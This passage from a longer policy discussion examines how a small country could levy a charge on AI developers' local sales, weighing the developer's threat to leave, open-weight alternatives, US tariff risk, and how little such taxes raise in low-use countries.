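A small country has enough power to collect a modest charge on local sales. If the developer in the example makes a 40% profit on those sales, it would lose $192 million a year by leaving, far more than the $14.4 million charge. If the developer refused to pay, the government could order local banks and app stores to deduct the charge from subscribers' payments. But if the country demanded 1% of the developer's worldwide revenue of $20 billion, the charge would be $200 million, and leaving would be cheaper. The developer might leave over a smaller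 sum to discourage other countries from copying the charge.

If residents can switch to a free open-weight model that is nearly as good, the country has less to lose when a developer threatens to leave. But the government would then have to collect from local server operators and businesses, where use is harder to detect.

A government can fix much of the hidden-use problem without help from other countries by charging cloud providers, chip importers and large businesses on its own territory, accepting approximate figures, and exempting users too small to audit. It can also avoid some conflicts by charging only for sales to its own residents. Even if every country charged 1% of local sales, a developer would owe no more than 1% of its worldwide revenue.

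No tax design can stop the United States from imposing tariffs or withholding chips. A country could reduce that risk by acting with others, since punishing 30 trading partners at once would cost American consumers and exporters far more than punishing one. To tax a share of a developer's worldwide profit, countries would still need the cooperation of the developer's home country, which has most of the records and the first claim on the tax.

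Charges on local use also raise the least money where people use AI least. If a second country of 50 million people had only 50,000 subscribers, the same 3% tax would raise $360,000, or less than a cent per person. The country could receive more only if richer countries agreed to share what they raised.
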